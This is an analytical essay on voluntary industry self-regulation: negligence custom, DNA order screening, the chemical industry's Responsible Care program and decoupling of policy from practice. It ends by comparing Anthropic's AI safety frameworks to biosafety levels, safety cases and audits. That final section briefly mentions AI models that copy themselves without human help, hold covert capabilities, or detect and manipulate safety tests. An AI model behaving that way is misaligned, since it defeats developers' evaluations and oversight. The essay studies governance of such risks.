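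Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, examined a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, by which they meant that a judge inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of a policy or procedure. Deference became more common over the period, and was most likely when the employee suing had little power and when the legal theory required the judge to rule on something nobody could observe. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on policies and procedures without asking whether they were adequate.

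A judge who has to decide what a manager was thinking may reasonably look for indirect evidence, and a working grievance procedure is some evidence of good faith. But if the judge doesn't ask whether the procedure works, an employer can satisfy the court with one that nobody dares to use. *When organizations rule* cannot show how often this happened, because court opinions record how judges explained their decisions, not what happened at work, and most disputes settle without an opinion. Still, the sample is large and covers 35 years, which makes it better evidence than most single-case histories of how a voluntary practice gained legal force.

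### Negligence law: The T.J. Hooper

Courts can give a voluntary practice legal weight even where no statute covers it. Under negligence law, a person who causes harm by failing to take reasonable care must usually pay for it, and courts can judge what is reasonable by looking at what others in the same trade do. If nearly every battery maker runs the nail test and one does not, a person injured by its battery can use that custom as evidence against it. A maker that did run the test can use the same custom in its defense.

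In March 1928 a storm sank two coal barges that the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing up the Atlantic coast. Other tugs had heard a warning on the radio and taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working receiver. The trial judge found that carrying a receiver was practically a universal custom among coastal tugs and held the two tugs' owner liable.

On appeal in 1932, Judge Learned Hand disagreed about the custom, writing that only one company had supplied its tugs with radios and the rest left the matter to their crews. He held the owner liable anyway. In his view, common practice is usually prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A reliable receiver cost little and could save a barge, and the courts had the final say on what care the law required.

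The decision matters for a young industry because one firm's practice can be used against all the others. If a single battery maker runs a cheap test that works, someone injured by a competitor's battery can cite that test as proof that the precaution was available, so competitors cannot protect themselves simply by agreeing to do nothing.

Hand later put the reasoning into a formula in another barge case. A person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than P × L, where P is the probability of harm that the precaution would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Juries seldom have exact figures, but suppose a battery lasts five years and has a one in 100,000 chance of catching fire each year, and the nail test halves the risk. The test then prevents 2.5 fires per 100,000 batteries over their lifetime. If the average fire does $400,000 of damage, the test is worth $10 per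 battery. A maker that could have run it for $2 per battery would be negligent not to, even if no competitor ran it, but a test that cost $15 would not be worth requiring.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in 1992 that judges should not overrule custom where the parties deal with each other by contract, as tug and barge companies do, because custom is likely to reflect what precautions are worth to them better than a judge's estimate. This argument is much weaker when the victim is a stranger. A neighbor whose hallway burns in a battery fire had no chance to pay a little more for a safer battery, so the custom between makers and buyers doesn't reflect what her safety is worth to her. Courts have deferred more to custom in medicine. American courts traditionally let the customs of doctors set the legal standard for doctors, and many states still largely do.

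Negligence law has limits as a way to establish a practice. It works only after somebody has suffered harm and can trace it to a particular defendant. The possible damages also don't deter a company that would go bankrupt long before paying them.

### Funders and legislators: screening orders for DNA

Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from companies that assemble it from chemicals. Some sequences come from dangerous viruses or toxins, and a customer could in principle use them to build a weapon. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA, delivered to a house in London. He could not have made the virus with it, but he had shown that the seller did not check the order for dangerous sequences.

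Companies in Europe and the United States began writing their own rules but disagreed about how thoroughly to screen orders. In 2009 two of the larger companies proposed that a computer compare each order with a fixed list of dangerous sequences, which would be fast and cheap. A rival group, made up mostly of European firms, wanted a human expert to examine any suspicious match. Scientists and officials criticized the cheaper plan. That November, five leading companies, including the two that had proposed it, formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with a protocol that included human review.

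Under the protocol, a company compares every ordered gene with a database of regulated pathogens. An expert reviews any match and decides whether the sequence is dangerous, since many harmless organisms share genes with harmful ones. The company also checks who the customer is and, if the sequence is worrying, why they want it. It keeps records for eight years. The founding members said they accounted for about 80 percent of the world's capacity to make genes, but nobody could punish a company that did not join. The cost of screening also took up a growing share of what customers paid as the price of DNA fell.

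The American government published voluntary guidance in 2010 that resembled the industry's rules, but it attached no penalty until April 2024. The White House science office then issued a framework under which researchers with federal funds would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that attested to screening. Customers would therefore enforce the rule through their purchases, since a company could still sell without screening but would lose many university laboratories as customers.

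The requirement was due to take effect in the spring of 2025. That January, President Trump revoked the executive order that the framework was based on, and in May he told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. His new order called for terms on screening in federal grants, which in some ways would make enforcement tougher. The deadline passed without a replacement, and laboratories did not know which rules to prepare for.

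In early 2026, no federal statute imposed a general requirement on American companies to screen their orders, although other laws restricted possession of some dangerous viruses and their complete genomes. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would direct the Department of Commerce to require screening. The European Commission had proposed a Biotech Act with its own screening duties in December 2025, but the European Parliament and the member states still had to approve it. Britain had relied on voluntary guidance since 2024. Seventeen years after the industry wrote its protocol, screening was a widespread norm among large companies but remained voluntary for most purposes.

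In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Selling the fragments was legal, so a law that only required companies to have a screening system might not have changed the result. The law would also have needed to set a standard for how well the system must perform.

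One advantage of voluntary screening is that the companies can improve it quickly. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that protein-design software could alter the sequences of known toxins enough to get them past screening programs. They had privately told the programs' makers, most of whom issued a fix before the researchers published. A regulation that specified the matching method would have taken longer to amend.

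### Speed and reversibility

| Mechanism | Who can penalize a firm that stops | Time to take hold | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers and insurers (nuclear plants) | Other utilities and their insurer, with the NRC behind them | Nine months from the accident to the institute | Insurers or the NRC ceasing to rely on the institute |
| Investors (FTSE4Good) | FTSE, by deleting the company | Two years from launch to the first mass threat of deletion | Companies losing interest in the index |
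| Professions and courts (grievance procedures) | Judges | 34 years from the statute to the Supreme Court's defense | A new precedent or statute |
| Negligence law (tug radios) | Judges and juries, after harm | Four years from the storm to the appeal | A new precedent or statute |
| Funders and legislators (DNA screening) | Agencies that award grants | 15 years from the protocol to the funding framework | A new executive order, as in 2025 |

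The organizations that enforced rules most quickly already had something firms wanted and could attach conditions to it without anyone's permission. FTSE could rewrite its criteria at a committee meeting, but it could have relaxed them just as easily. Companies that stay in a scheme to protect their reputation may also leave together when opinion shifts. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a voluntary group of banks with climate targets, lost the six largest American banks in the weeks before Trump returned to office in January 2025, and it closed that October.

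Grievance procedures were much harder to remove. Federal pressure on employers weakened after 1980, and Meyer and Scott found that the procedures spread more slowly afterward but did not decline. By then, personnel departments ran them, employees expected them, and managers had begun to defend them as good management, a reason that did not depend on who was president.

The nuclear institute started quickly and was slow to weaken, probably because several enforcers supported one another. A utility that wanted to leave would have had to satisfy its insurer and the NRC as well as its peers. The DNA framework relied on a single office in the White House, and one signature was enough to suspend it. These are only five cases, and all are well known because they produced results.

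Being hard to reverse is useful only if the practice is good. When a court accepts a particular grievance procedure, employers have a reason to keep it but no reason to find out whether another would work better. Negligence law avoids this problem to some extent, because under Hand's test judges consider which precautions are available at the time. A judge could apply the same test to radios in 1932 and to satellite forecasts today.

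### Whether incumbents write the rules to suit themselves

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. There is even more reason to suspect this of rules that firms write themselves. Established companies might write weak rules to avoid government regulation, or strict rules that new competitors can't afford to follow.

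Strict rules can put small firms at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. Suppose the battery makers agree to destroy 299 cells from each batch in the nail test. A large manufacturer that makes batches of 100,000 loses about 0.3 percent of its output, while a small one that makes batches of 3,000 loses about 10 percent. The rule is the same for both, but it could drive the small firm out of business, and the large firm can truthfully say that it asks nobody to do more than it does itself.

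Companies sometimes deliberately use voluntary rules to keep out competitors. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, writes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 it considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which until then had run in steel pipes. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where they voted as instructed and defeated the proposal by 394 to 390. The makers of plastic pipe went to court, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the largest of the steel producers could be liable under antitrust law.

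The cases in nuclear power, share indexes, employment and DNA synthesis support the charge to different degrees. The charge fits grievance procedures best. Employers' own managers designed them, judges came to treat them as evidence in employers' favor, and the employees they were meant to protect had little part in either step. FTSE kept its criteria loose enough for about half the eligible companies to meet, but it did so for its own commercial reasons, and it gave campaigners seats on the committee. In DNA synthesis, large companies proposed a cheap standard that suited them, but other incumbents with a stricter standard helped to defeat it.

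Nuclear utilities also wrote their own rules, but they had an unusual reason to make them strict. Each could lose its plants if another company had an accident, and since most were regional monopolies, they had few competitors that the rules could shut out. Self-interest can produce demanding rules when firms suffer from one another's failures. Self-interest is less reliable when most of the harm falls on outsiders, such as neighbors harmed when an electric bicycle catches fire.

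Firms often know the most about the hazard, which is another argument for industry rules. The NRC had fewer people who had run a reactor than the utilities did, and a civil servant in 2009 would have struggled to say which DNA matches were false alarms. Excluding the firms would remove their bias but also much of the expertise. Observers can check whether anyone outside the industry has the power to change a rule when the leading firms object. The judge in *The T.J. Hooper* had that power and used it against nearly a whole trade. The employees in the discrimination cases could only ask a judge to look beyond the procedure, and over the years fewer judges did.

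## Adoption on paper and adoption in practice

An American employer could satisfy many judges with a grievance procedure that its employees were afraid to use. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organization does not carry out a policy, or carries it out without getting the intended result. Either can happen after a voluntary rule has spread through an industry, so the number of signatures does not measure how many firms have changed.

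### Why organizations keep rules and work apart

Researchers who watched people at work repeatedly found that staff broke rules, ignored decisions and kept inspections too vague to catch much. These findings cast doubt on organization theorists' earlier assumption that companies set up departments and procedures because these coordinate work well. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain why organizations would keep adding rules that did not control anybody's work.

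Their explanation is that an organization's formal structure, which includes its departments, job titles and written policies, earns it legitimacy. Professions, courts and public opinion largely settle what a proper structure contains. A battery maker with a safety department looks responsible and can answer a charge of negligence more easily, even if the department has never prevented a fire.

Following a formal policy can interfere with the work. A test that impresses an insurer may delay a shipment. Managers would lose sales by enforcing the test and lose the insurer's approval by openly dropping it. According to Meyer and Rowan, organizations escape this choice by keeping the policy while letting staff work as before. They avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap between policy and practice, and rely instead on "a logic of confidence and good faith", in which the insurer trusts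 the safety director, who trusts the technicians.

Gondo and Amis (2013), in *Variations in Practice Adoption*, draw a second motive for adopting a practice on paper from the same theory, which is that outsiders can make conflicting demands. A regulator may want the maker to hold every batch for a week while buyers want delivery in two days, and the maker can satisfy both on paper.

A company's practice can differ from its stated policy without anyone intending to deceive. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. It found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination from headquarters, some gaps were deliberate and others emerged without anyone planning them.

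Even people who believe in a new practice can adopt it on paper without fully carrying it out. Gondo and Amis cite a study of 16 hospitals that adopted a new technology for heart surgery. To use it well, operating room staff had to change how they spoke to one another across ranks. At the less successful hospitals, the old hierarchy remained because staff never noticed that it was in the way, not because they chose to keep it.

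Gondo and Amis suspect that when arguments make a practice easy to accept, people think less about how to carry it out. If so, an advocate who makes the nail test sound as familiar as a crash test may win quick agreement from factories that then change nothing. The argument is theoretical, and the hospitals illustrate it but don't prove it.

### One rule that fails in two ways

A firm can adopt a policy without carrying it out. Suppose a battery maker requires a technician to drive a nail through 299 cells from each batch before the batch leaves the factory, and scraps the batch if any cell burns. In the busy season, the shipping manager sends batches out while the technician is still testing them, and the technician fills in the forms afterwards.

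A new manager then enforces the rule. The firm holds every batch until its result comes back, and it scraps several. But suppose most fires start because cheap chargers damage cells that left the factory in good condition. Then about as many bicycles burn as before, even though the firm now follows its policy exactly.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. They argue that researchers have concentrated on the first while the second has become more common and more consequential. Organizations are under growing pressure to show that they do what they promise, so more of them do, even when nobody knows whether the promised practice works.

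They expect such organizations to grow more complicated, to reform themselves constantly and to divert resources from their main purpose. The battery maker might hire an officer to count punctured cells and another to audit the count. After each bad year its engineers would revise the procedure, which would leave them less time to design a safer charger.

An inspector can catch the shipping manager by spending a day in the factory, but the trouble with the chargers would show up only in records of fires. Similarly, an AI developer could run every test its safety framework promises and still miss the ability that matters.

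### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of the industry rose from 40 to 58 percent, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

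The industry's American trade body, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership. The program had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, and other industries had modeled programs on it.

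The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but set no targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, its chief executive signed the assessment, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

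The association had some excuse for not using penalties, since antitrust law often restricts those that competitors may impose on one another. It also hoped that it wouldn't need them. Executives met often, and those from lagging firms might feel ashamed in front of their peers, come to share their values, or learn cheaper ways to cut waste. Economists doubted that this peer influence would be enough.

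### What happened to members' pollution

American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports up to 1996 from 3,606 chemical facilities, which belonged to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participants were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox compared them with the remaining firms.

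A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each release by toxicity. On their scale, a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, the disinfectant. They then estimated what a facility of a given size, making a given type of product, would normally emit in that year. If *E* is a facility's weighted emissions and *E\** is the normal amount, its relative emissions are

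*RE* = *E* − *E\**

which they converted to a standard scale. A positive score means that the facility is dirty for its kind. A firm's score is the average for its facilities, weighted by size, and its improvement is the amount by which the score falls from one year to the next.

Members improved more slowly than non-members of similar size, visibility and starting pollution. The gap grew by 0.045 a year, or about 6 percent of the standard deviation of firms' scores (0.80). When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They therefore claim with some confidence that the program did not help, but are more cautious about whether it did harm.

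After 1990, non-members cut their total weighted emissions faster than before, by about 11 percentage points a year, while members sped up by only about 2 points. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and officials may have turned their attention to non-members.

A member could meanwhile report excellent progress, because the whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade for reasons that had little to do with the program. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the main causes were public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

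Of everything in the six codes, these results cover only releases of toxic chemicals. The statistical models explain only a small part of why some firms improved more than others. Members may have reported their releases more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

### Joining for cover

King and Lenox also found that large firms, well-known firms and firms that made mostly chemicals were more likely to join, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to join, as were firms in the more polluting branches of the industry.

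Economists call it adverse selection when firms join a voluntary program because outsiders can't see how bad they are. Suppose half of all battery makers have one fire a year for every 100,000 batteries and the other half have five. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they expect three from any maker. An association then offers a badge to every maker that applies, and campaigners start investigating those without one. Careless makers join at once because they have a lot to hide, while careful makers gain less from joining because an investigation wouldn't harm them.

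If enough careless makers join, the badge starts to mark careless firms instead of careful ones. Careful makers may then leave, which makes the remaining group even worse. The economist George Akerlof described the same spiral in the used-car market, where sellers of good cars withdraw because buyers will pay only an average car's price.

The spiral did not start in the chemical industry. King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving or that dirty ones were joining in large numbers after 1990. Large companies such as DuPont probably had too much at stake in the industry's reputation to leave.

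It is also unclear from the figures why the dirty firms joined. Some may have wanted protection from lawsuits and campaigners. Others may have wanted the help available in the program's many workshops on waste reduction. But firms that joined for help should have improved afterwards, and on average members did not improve faster than non-members.

Adverse selection concerns which firms join. Firms may also make less effort after joining because membership relieves the pressure on them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists both as obstacles to self-regulation, along with free riding, in which a firm benefits from the industry's better reputation and leaves the expense to others. All three would lead to slower improvement among members, so the pollution figures alone are not enough to tell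 them apart.

### A second study of the same program

Because firms chose whether to join, simply comparing members with non-members may make the program look better or worse than it was. Firms that were about to cut pollution anyway might have joined to get the credit, while firms that found pollution hard to cut might have joined to get advice.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* deals with this by using the fact that a company joins on behalf of all its plants. If local politics in New Jersey forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, meeting the program's codes then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. If it joins, its Louisiana plant belongs to a member for a reason that has nothing to do with Louisiana. Such pressures on a company's other plants make it possible to estimate the effect of membership separately from the plant's own reasons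 to clean up.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also objected to the data King and Lenox had used to estimate the size of facilities in some years. The estimates relied on the change in production that plants reported to the government, which plants could report inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead divided each plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by its number of employees that year.

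This version of the study followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to statistically similar non-members' plants. In several versions of the calculation, membership raised air pollution by 7 to 9 percent. The average plant was cutting its air pollution by about 6 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly a year of reductions.

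The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms over the same years. Its estimate of the increase is larger, at about 16 percent.

By contrast, the raw figures favor members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report in a footnote that members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2000, while non-members' fell by 2.6 percent. A trade association could have published those figures truthfully, but they don't account for differences between the two groups. Members tended to start out dirtier, and King and Lenox had found that dirty firms generally improved faster whether or not they belonged. Members also differed from non-members in size and in what they produced.

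The method assumes that a cleaner process at the New Jersey plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. This is a weak point, because a company that invents such a process would surely consider using it elsewhere. The researchers ran statistical checks on the assumption, and sharing a process between plants would tend to make members look cleaner anyway. The number of employees is also a rough measure of output, because a plant that replaces workers with machines will seem to pollute more per worker. Still, two teams used different methods, and neither found that the program had reduced pollution.

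Other voluntary programs have done better. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some economists find that such programs cut pollution considerably, while others, "with equal conviction", find that they are useless or worse.

### Accidents and auditors

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reached a much more favorable conclusion about safety than about pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds in the years before it required outside checks on its codes. They studied accidents serious enough for companies to report to the federal workplace safety agency.

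The same companies may have followed Responsible Care's code on accidents while only claiming to follow its code on pollution. This difference is probably not a coincidence. A likely explanation is that explosions are expensive for the company that has them. Accidents cost the American chemical industry between $3 billion and $5 billion a year, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on people who live nearby.

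The association began requiring outside checks in 2002, starting with plant security, and from 2005 it required every member to be certified by an independent auditor. An auditor who compares a company's procedures with the association's requirements can close the gap between policy and practice, but even a perfect audit of this kind won't show whether the procedures reduce air pollution.

To learn what the auditors achieved, researchers therefore have to measure results at the plants. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* is designed to do this for accidents, with data on 1,460 facilities of 956 firms from 1995 to 2010. It compares members with similar non-members before and after certification became compulsory. This comparison is convincing only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the requirement, which is doubtful for these years because chemical companies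 had tightened security after the attacks of September 2001, and large, well-known ones had the most reason to.

Firms can also hold a certificate without fully complying with the standard. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that had all been audited and certified to international management standards. How far the firms complied varied, depending partly on whether their customers monitored them and were likely to penalize noncompliance.

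### When firms kept their promises

Voluntary commitments may still work without a penalty written into them, despite the chemical industry's experience. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for their own violations, report them and correct them, and Short and Toffel asked which of these facilities followed through.

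Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Both findings can hold even though surveillance is useful mainly because punishment may follow. A firm that promises something in the week it receives a threat wants the threat to go away, and the promise alone may achieve that, but steady inspection continues after the firm signs.

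Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. This makes adverse selection more worrying, because the firms that gain most from appearing to behave well are the least likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on firms' good intentions where they exist but can't replace enforcement.

Their study also has a selection problem. Firms that volunteer when nobody is threatening them may already have been better run, in which case the absence of a threat did not improve them. The finding about surveillance is less open to this objection, and it agrees with King and Lenox's comparison of Responsible Care with the nuclear institute, which had a federal regulator behind it. King and Lenox propose that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who have no stake in protecting members and know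 enough to catch violations.

### How an empty promise can become a real one

Many institutional researchers think it is a mistake to dismiss a policy just because a company adopted it for show. A company that wants to appear safe has to hire somebody to write the safety report. That person has usually trained in safety, believes in it and wants a bigger budget. Outsiders read the report and quote it back to the company, which then has to either do what it said or explain in public why it didn't.

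In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik describes a government agency in a post-communist country whose leaders disliked a policy and adopted it only formally. To keep up appearances, they recruited people who knew how to operate it. These recruits believed in the policy, and as they grew in number and seniority, they put it into practice.

Enforcing rules that had been adopted only on paper can be painful. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett followed an American elementary school whose teachers had long worked much as they liked, despite official accountability rules. When a new principal enforced the rules, turmoil followed. This is consistent with Meyer and Rowan's theory that the gap between rules and work lets people get on with their jobs.

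Both are single cases, and they became interesting because the gap closed.

Responsible Care is a more useful test, because researchers can follow it from the beginning. By 2001, twelve years after it began, the program had shown no benefit in reducing members' pollution, so hiring staff and holding workshops were evidently not enough. The rules became stricter after that. When the Duke Chronicle asked about King and Lenox's findings in 2002, an official replied that the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added outside verification for security. The trade journalist Basta thought the program might well have started as a way to head off regulation, and so found its later compulsory audits remarkable.

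King thinks the criticism helped. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that says his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the program. He is not a neutral judge of his own research, and fear of terrorism gave the association another reason to act. But industry leaders were already saying in the late 1990s that the results had been disappointing. They could have ignored complaints about chemical companies' greed more easily than evidence that members did no better than non-members at something the association had promised in writing.

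### Telling hollow adoption from slow adoption

In the first few years, a firm that is slowly learning to follow a rule looks much like one that never intends to, because both have a written policy, a new member of staff and poor results.

One difference is whether the rule has ever made the firm give something up. A safety director may have the authority to hold back a shipment, but outsiders learn more from whether she has used it and what happened to her afterwards.

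A test record with no failures can be a sign that the tests aren't being done. Suppose that one batch of batteries in 50 has a flaw that affects one cell in 100. A maker that honestly tests 299 cells from each of 400 batches a year should catch seven or eight bad batches. Its chance of catching none is less than one in 2,000. If its forms show no failures for a year, either its cells are much better than other makers' or the technician is recording tests he didn't do.

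Outsiders can also watch how a firm responds when someone quotes its promise back to it. The firm may change its conduct, or it may change the wording so that nobody can quote it again. The chemical association moved from self-assessment to outside auditors, which made its members' promises easier to check. A firm that replaces "299 cells" with "an appropriate sample" makes its promise harder to check. It could have a good technical reason for the change, but it should be able to explain it.

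None of these signs can show that a faithfully followed rule works. That requires a comparison with firms that don't follow it. King and Lenox could make this comparison only because the law required every large chemical plant to report its releases, whether or not its owner had joined the program. They warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. A battery association, for example, would need accurate fire counts from companies that had refused to join.

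## The familiar models and causal claims behind AI safety frameworks

Nobody has data on AI safety frameworks comparable to the pollution reports that King and Lenox used to test the chemical industry's program. Developers wrote the frameworks to prevent catastrophes that have not happened, such as a terrorist making a pandemic virus with a chatbot's help, so they cannot show that such events have become less frequent. They have instead compared the frameworks to practices in older fields and explained why the frameworks ought to work.

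Anthropic published the first framework and intended the practice to spread. The Indian Express article *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes a February 2026 post in which the company recalled hoping that such policies would become "voluntary industry standards" or inform laws. Because Anthropic had this aim, publishing the framework was a form of institutional work.

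### AI Safety Levels and biosafety levels

Biologists who handle dangerous germs follow a system of four biosafety levels, which two American health agencies set out in a 1984 manual. At level 1, staff work at an open bench and wash their hands afterwards. At level 4, they wear suits with their own air supply or reach into sealed cabinets. The manual recommends a level for many known pathogens, and a laboratory with the right equipment and training can work on even the most dangerous.

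Anthropic (2023) described the AI Safety Levels in its first Responsible Scaling Policy as "modeled loosely" on this scheme.

| Level | Typical germ | Typical AI model, in the 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | A chess program, or a language model from 2018 |
| 2 | Salmonella | Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | A model that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of acting and copying itself without human help |
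| 4 | Ebola virus | Not yet defined |

Anthropic copied the numbered levels used in biosafety and the rule that each level adds precautions to those below it. It also copied the assumption that dangerous work can go ahead with enough care, and wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development" of powerful models. People who wanted a halt to AI development had reason to object to this part of the comparison, because biosafety levels specify how laboratories should handle existing pathogens such as Ebola but don't address whether anyone should create more dangerous ones.

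Anthropic itself pointed out the main weakness of the analogy with biosafety levels. The highest biosafety levels cover known pathogens, while the higher AI levels were for systems nobody had built. The company called this "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model.

A biologist usually knows what is in a tube before opening it, but a developer has to build a model and then find out what it can do. The model's abilities may also grow later if someone gives it new tools or trains it a little more. Laboratories keep germs contained, but developers sell access to their models, so Anthropic wrote one set of measures for containing a model and another for releasing it. Only the first has a close counterpart in a laboratory. The health agencies could also learn from past accidents, including the 3,921 infections caught in laboratories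 that a survey published in 1976 had counted. The agencies wrote the manual for the laboratories, whereas Anthropic wrote its own levels and decided which one applied to each model.

Anthropic later revised its analogy with biosafety levels, as the designers of the sustainability reporting guidelines had revised theirs. Biologists sort germs into risk groups and precautions into biosafety levels. Anthropic at first used "AI Safety Level" for both the model and the precautions. In October 2024 it limited the term to precautions, which brought its scheme closer to the biological one.

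Anthropic later moved away from the biosafety model. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define each level in advance, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, uses the levels only for precautions that Anthropic already takes. For future models, it describes a fixed list of controls as "overly rigid." The biosafety manual's authority depends largely on such lists, so Anthropic's levels now share little with biosafety levels beyond the name.

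Biosafety was also a risky comparison in 2023, because American intelligence agencies were publicly disagreeing about whether a laboratory accident had started the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Safety cases

When Anthropic gave up fixed lists, it turned to the safety case, a written argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear operators have to produce safety cases. After explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, new rules in 1992 extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas. A company could no longer operate a platform until the safety regulator had accepted its case. The burden of proof is on the operator rather than the regulator.

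Anthropic wrote in its change log that "safety case methodologies" inspired its October 2024 revision. Staff had previously planned to run tests that the board approved in advance. Under the new rule, they had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from any dangerous threshold. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic goes further and recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its systems will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

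Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of such an argument, in a layout that a British safety engineer would recognize. The section on misalignment, which means an AI system acting on aims that its developers did not intend, has eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and several later claims depend on subsidiary ones. A separate part lists reasons the argument might be wrong.

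The engineer would also ask who had accepted the case. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own assessment is adequate.

An oil company also has much better evidence than an AI developer. Engineers know roughly how long a steel beam lasts in a gas fire and how often a given type of pump breaks down. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today," and models may have improved faster than this kind of evidence. The 2026 policy also acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, whereas an oil platform doesn't behave differently when it is inspected.

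A safety case can fail even when engineers understand the machine. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and officials had recently compiled a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. An AI company that wants to release a model has at least as strong an incentive to believe its own argument that the model is safe.

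### Outside reviewers and financial auditors

Anthropic's 2026 policy sets up something like a financial audit for the Risk Reports the company publishes every three to six months. In a full external review, the reviewer reads a version with almost nothing removed and publishes an opinion on it. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work must have no close personal ties there. The reviewer also assesses the "materiality" of what Anthropic left out of the public version. The designers of sustainability reports borrowed the same term from accounting in 2006.

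The policy doesn't compare these reviewers to accountants, so the idea that it borrows from finance is an inference from such features. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and says no well-established organizations or procedures exist for it. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for federal law that mentions licensing evaluators, much as American states license accountants.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report for February 2026 in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, which saw some non-public material, concluded in its updated review that the section did not adequately support this claim. It objected particularly to the small sample and question framing of a survey about how people used the model. It also cited its own earlier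 research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

The outside reviewer was willing to criticize, which is a good sign. But Anthropic's policy doesn't oblige it to change course when a reviewer disagrees, whereas an adverse opinion from an accountant can alarm a company's lenders or get its shares suspended. Accountants also work to detailed standards and can write to a bank to check that the cash is there, while a reviewer of a Risk Report has to judge a forecast with no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough.

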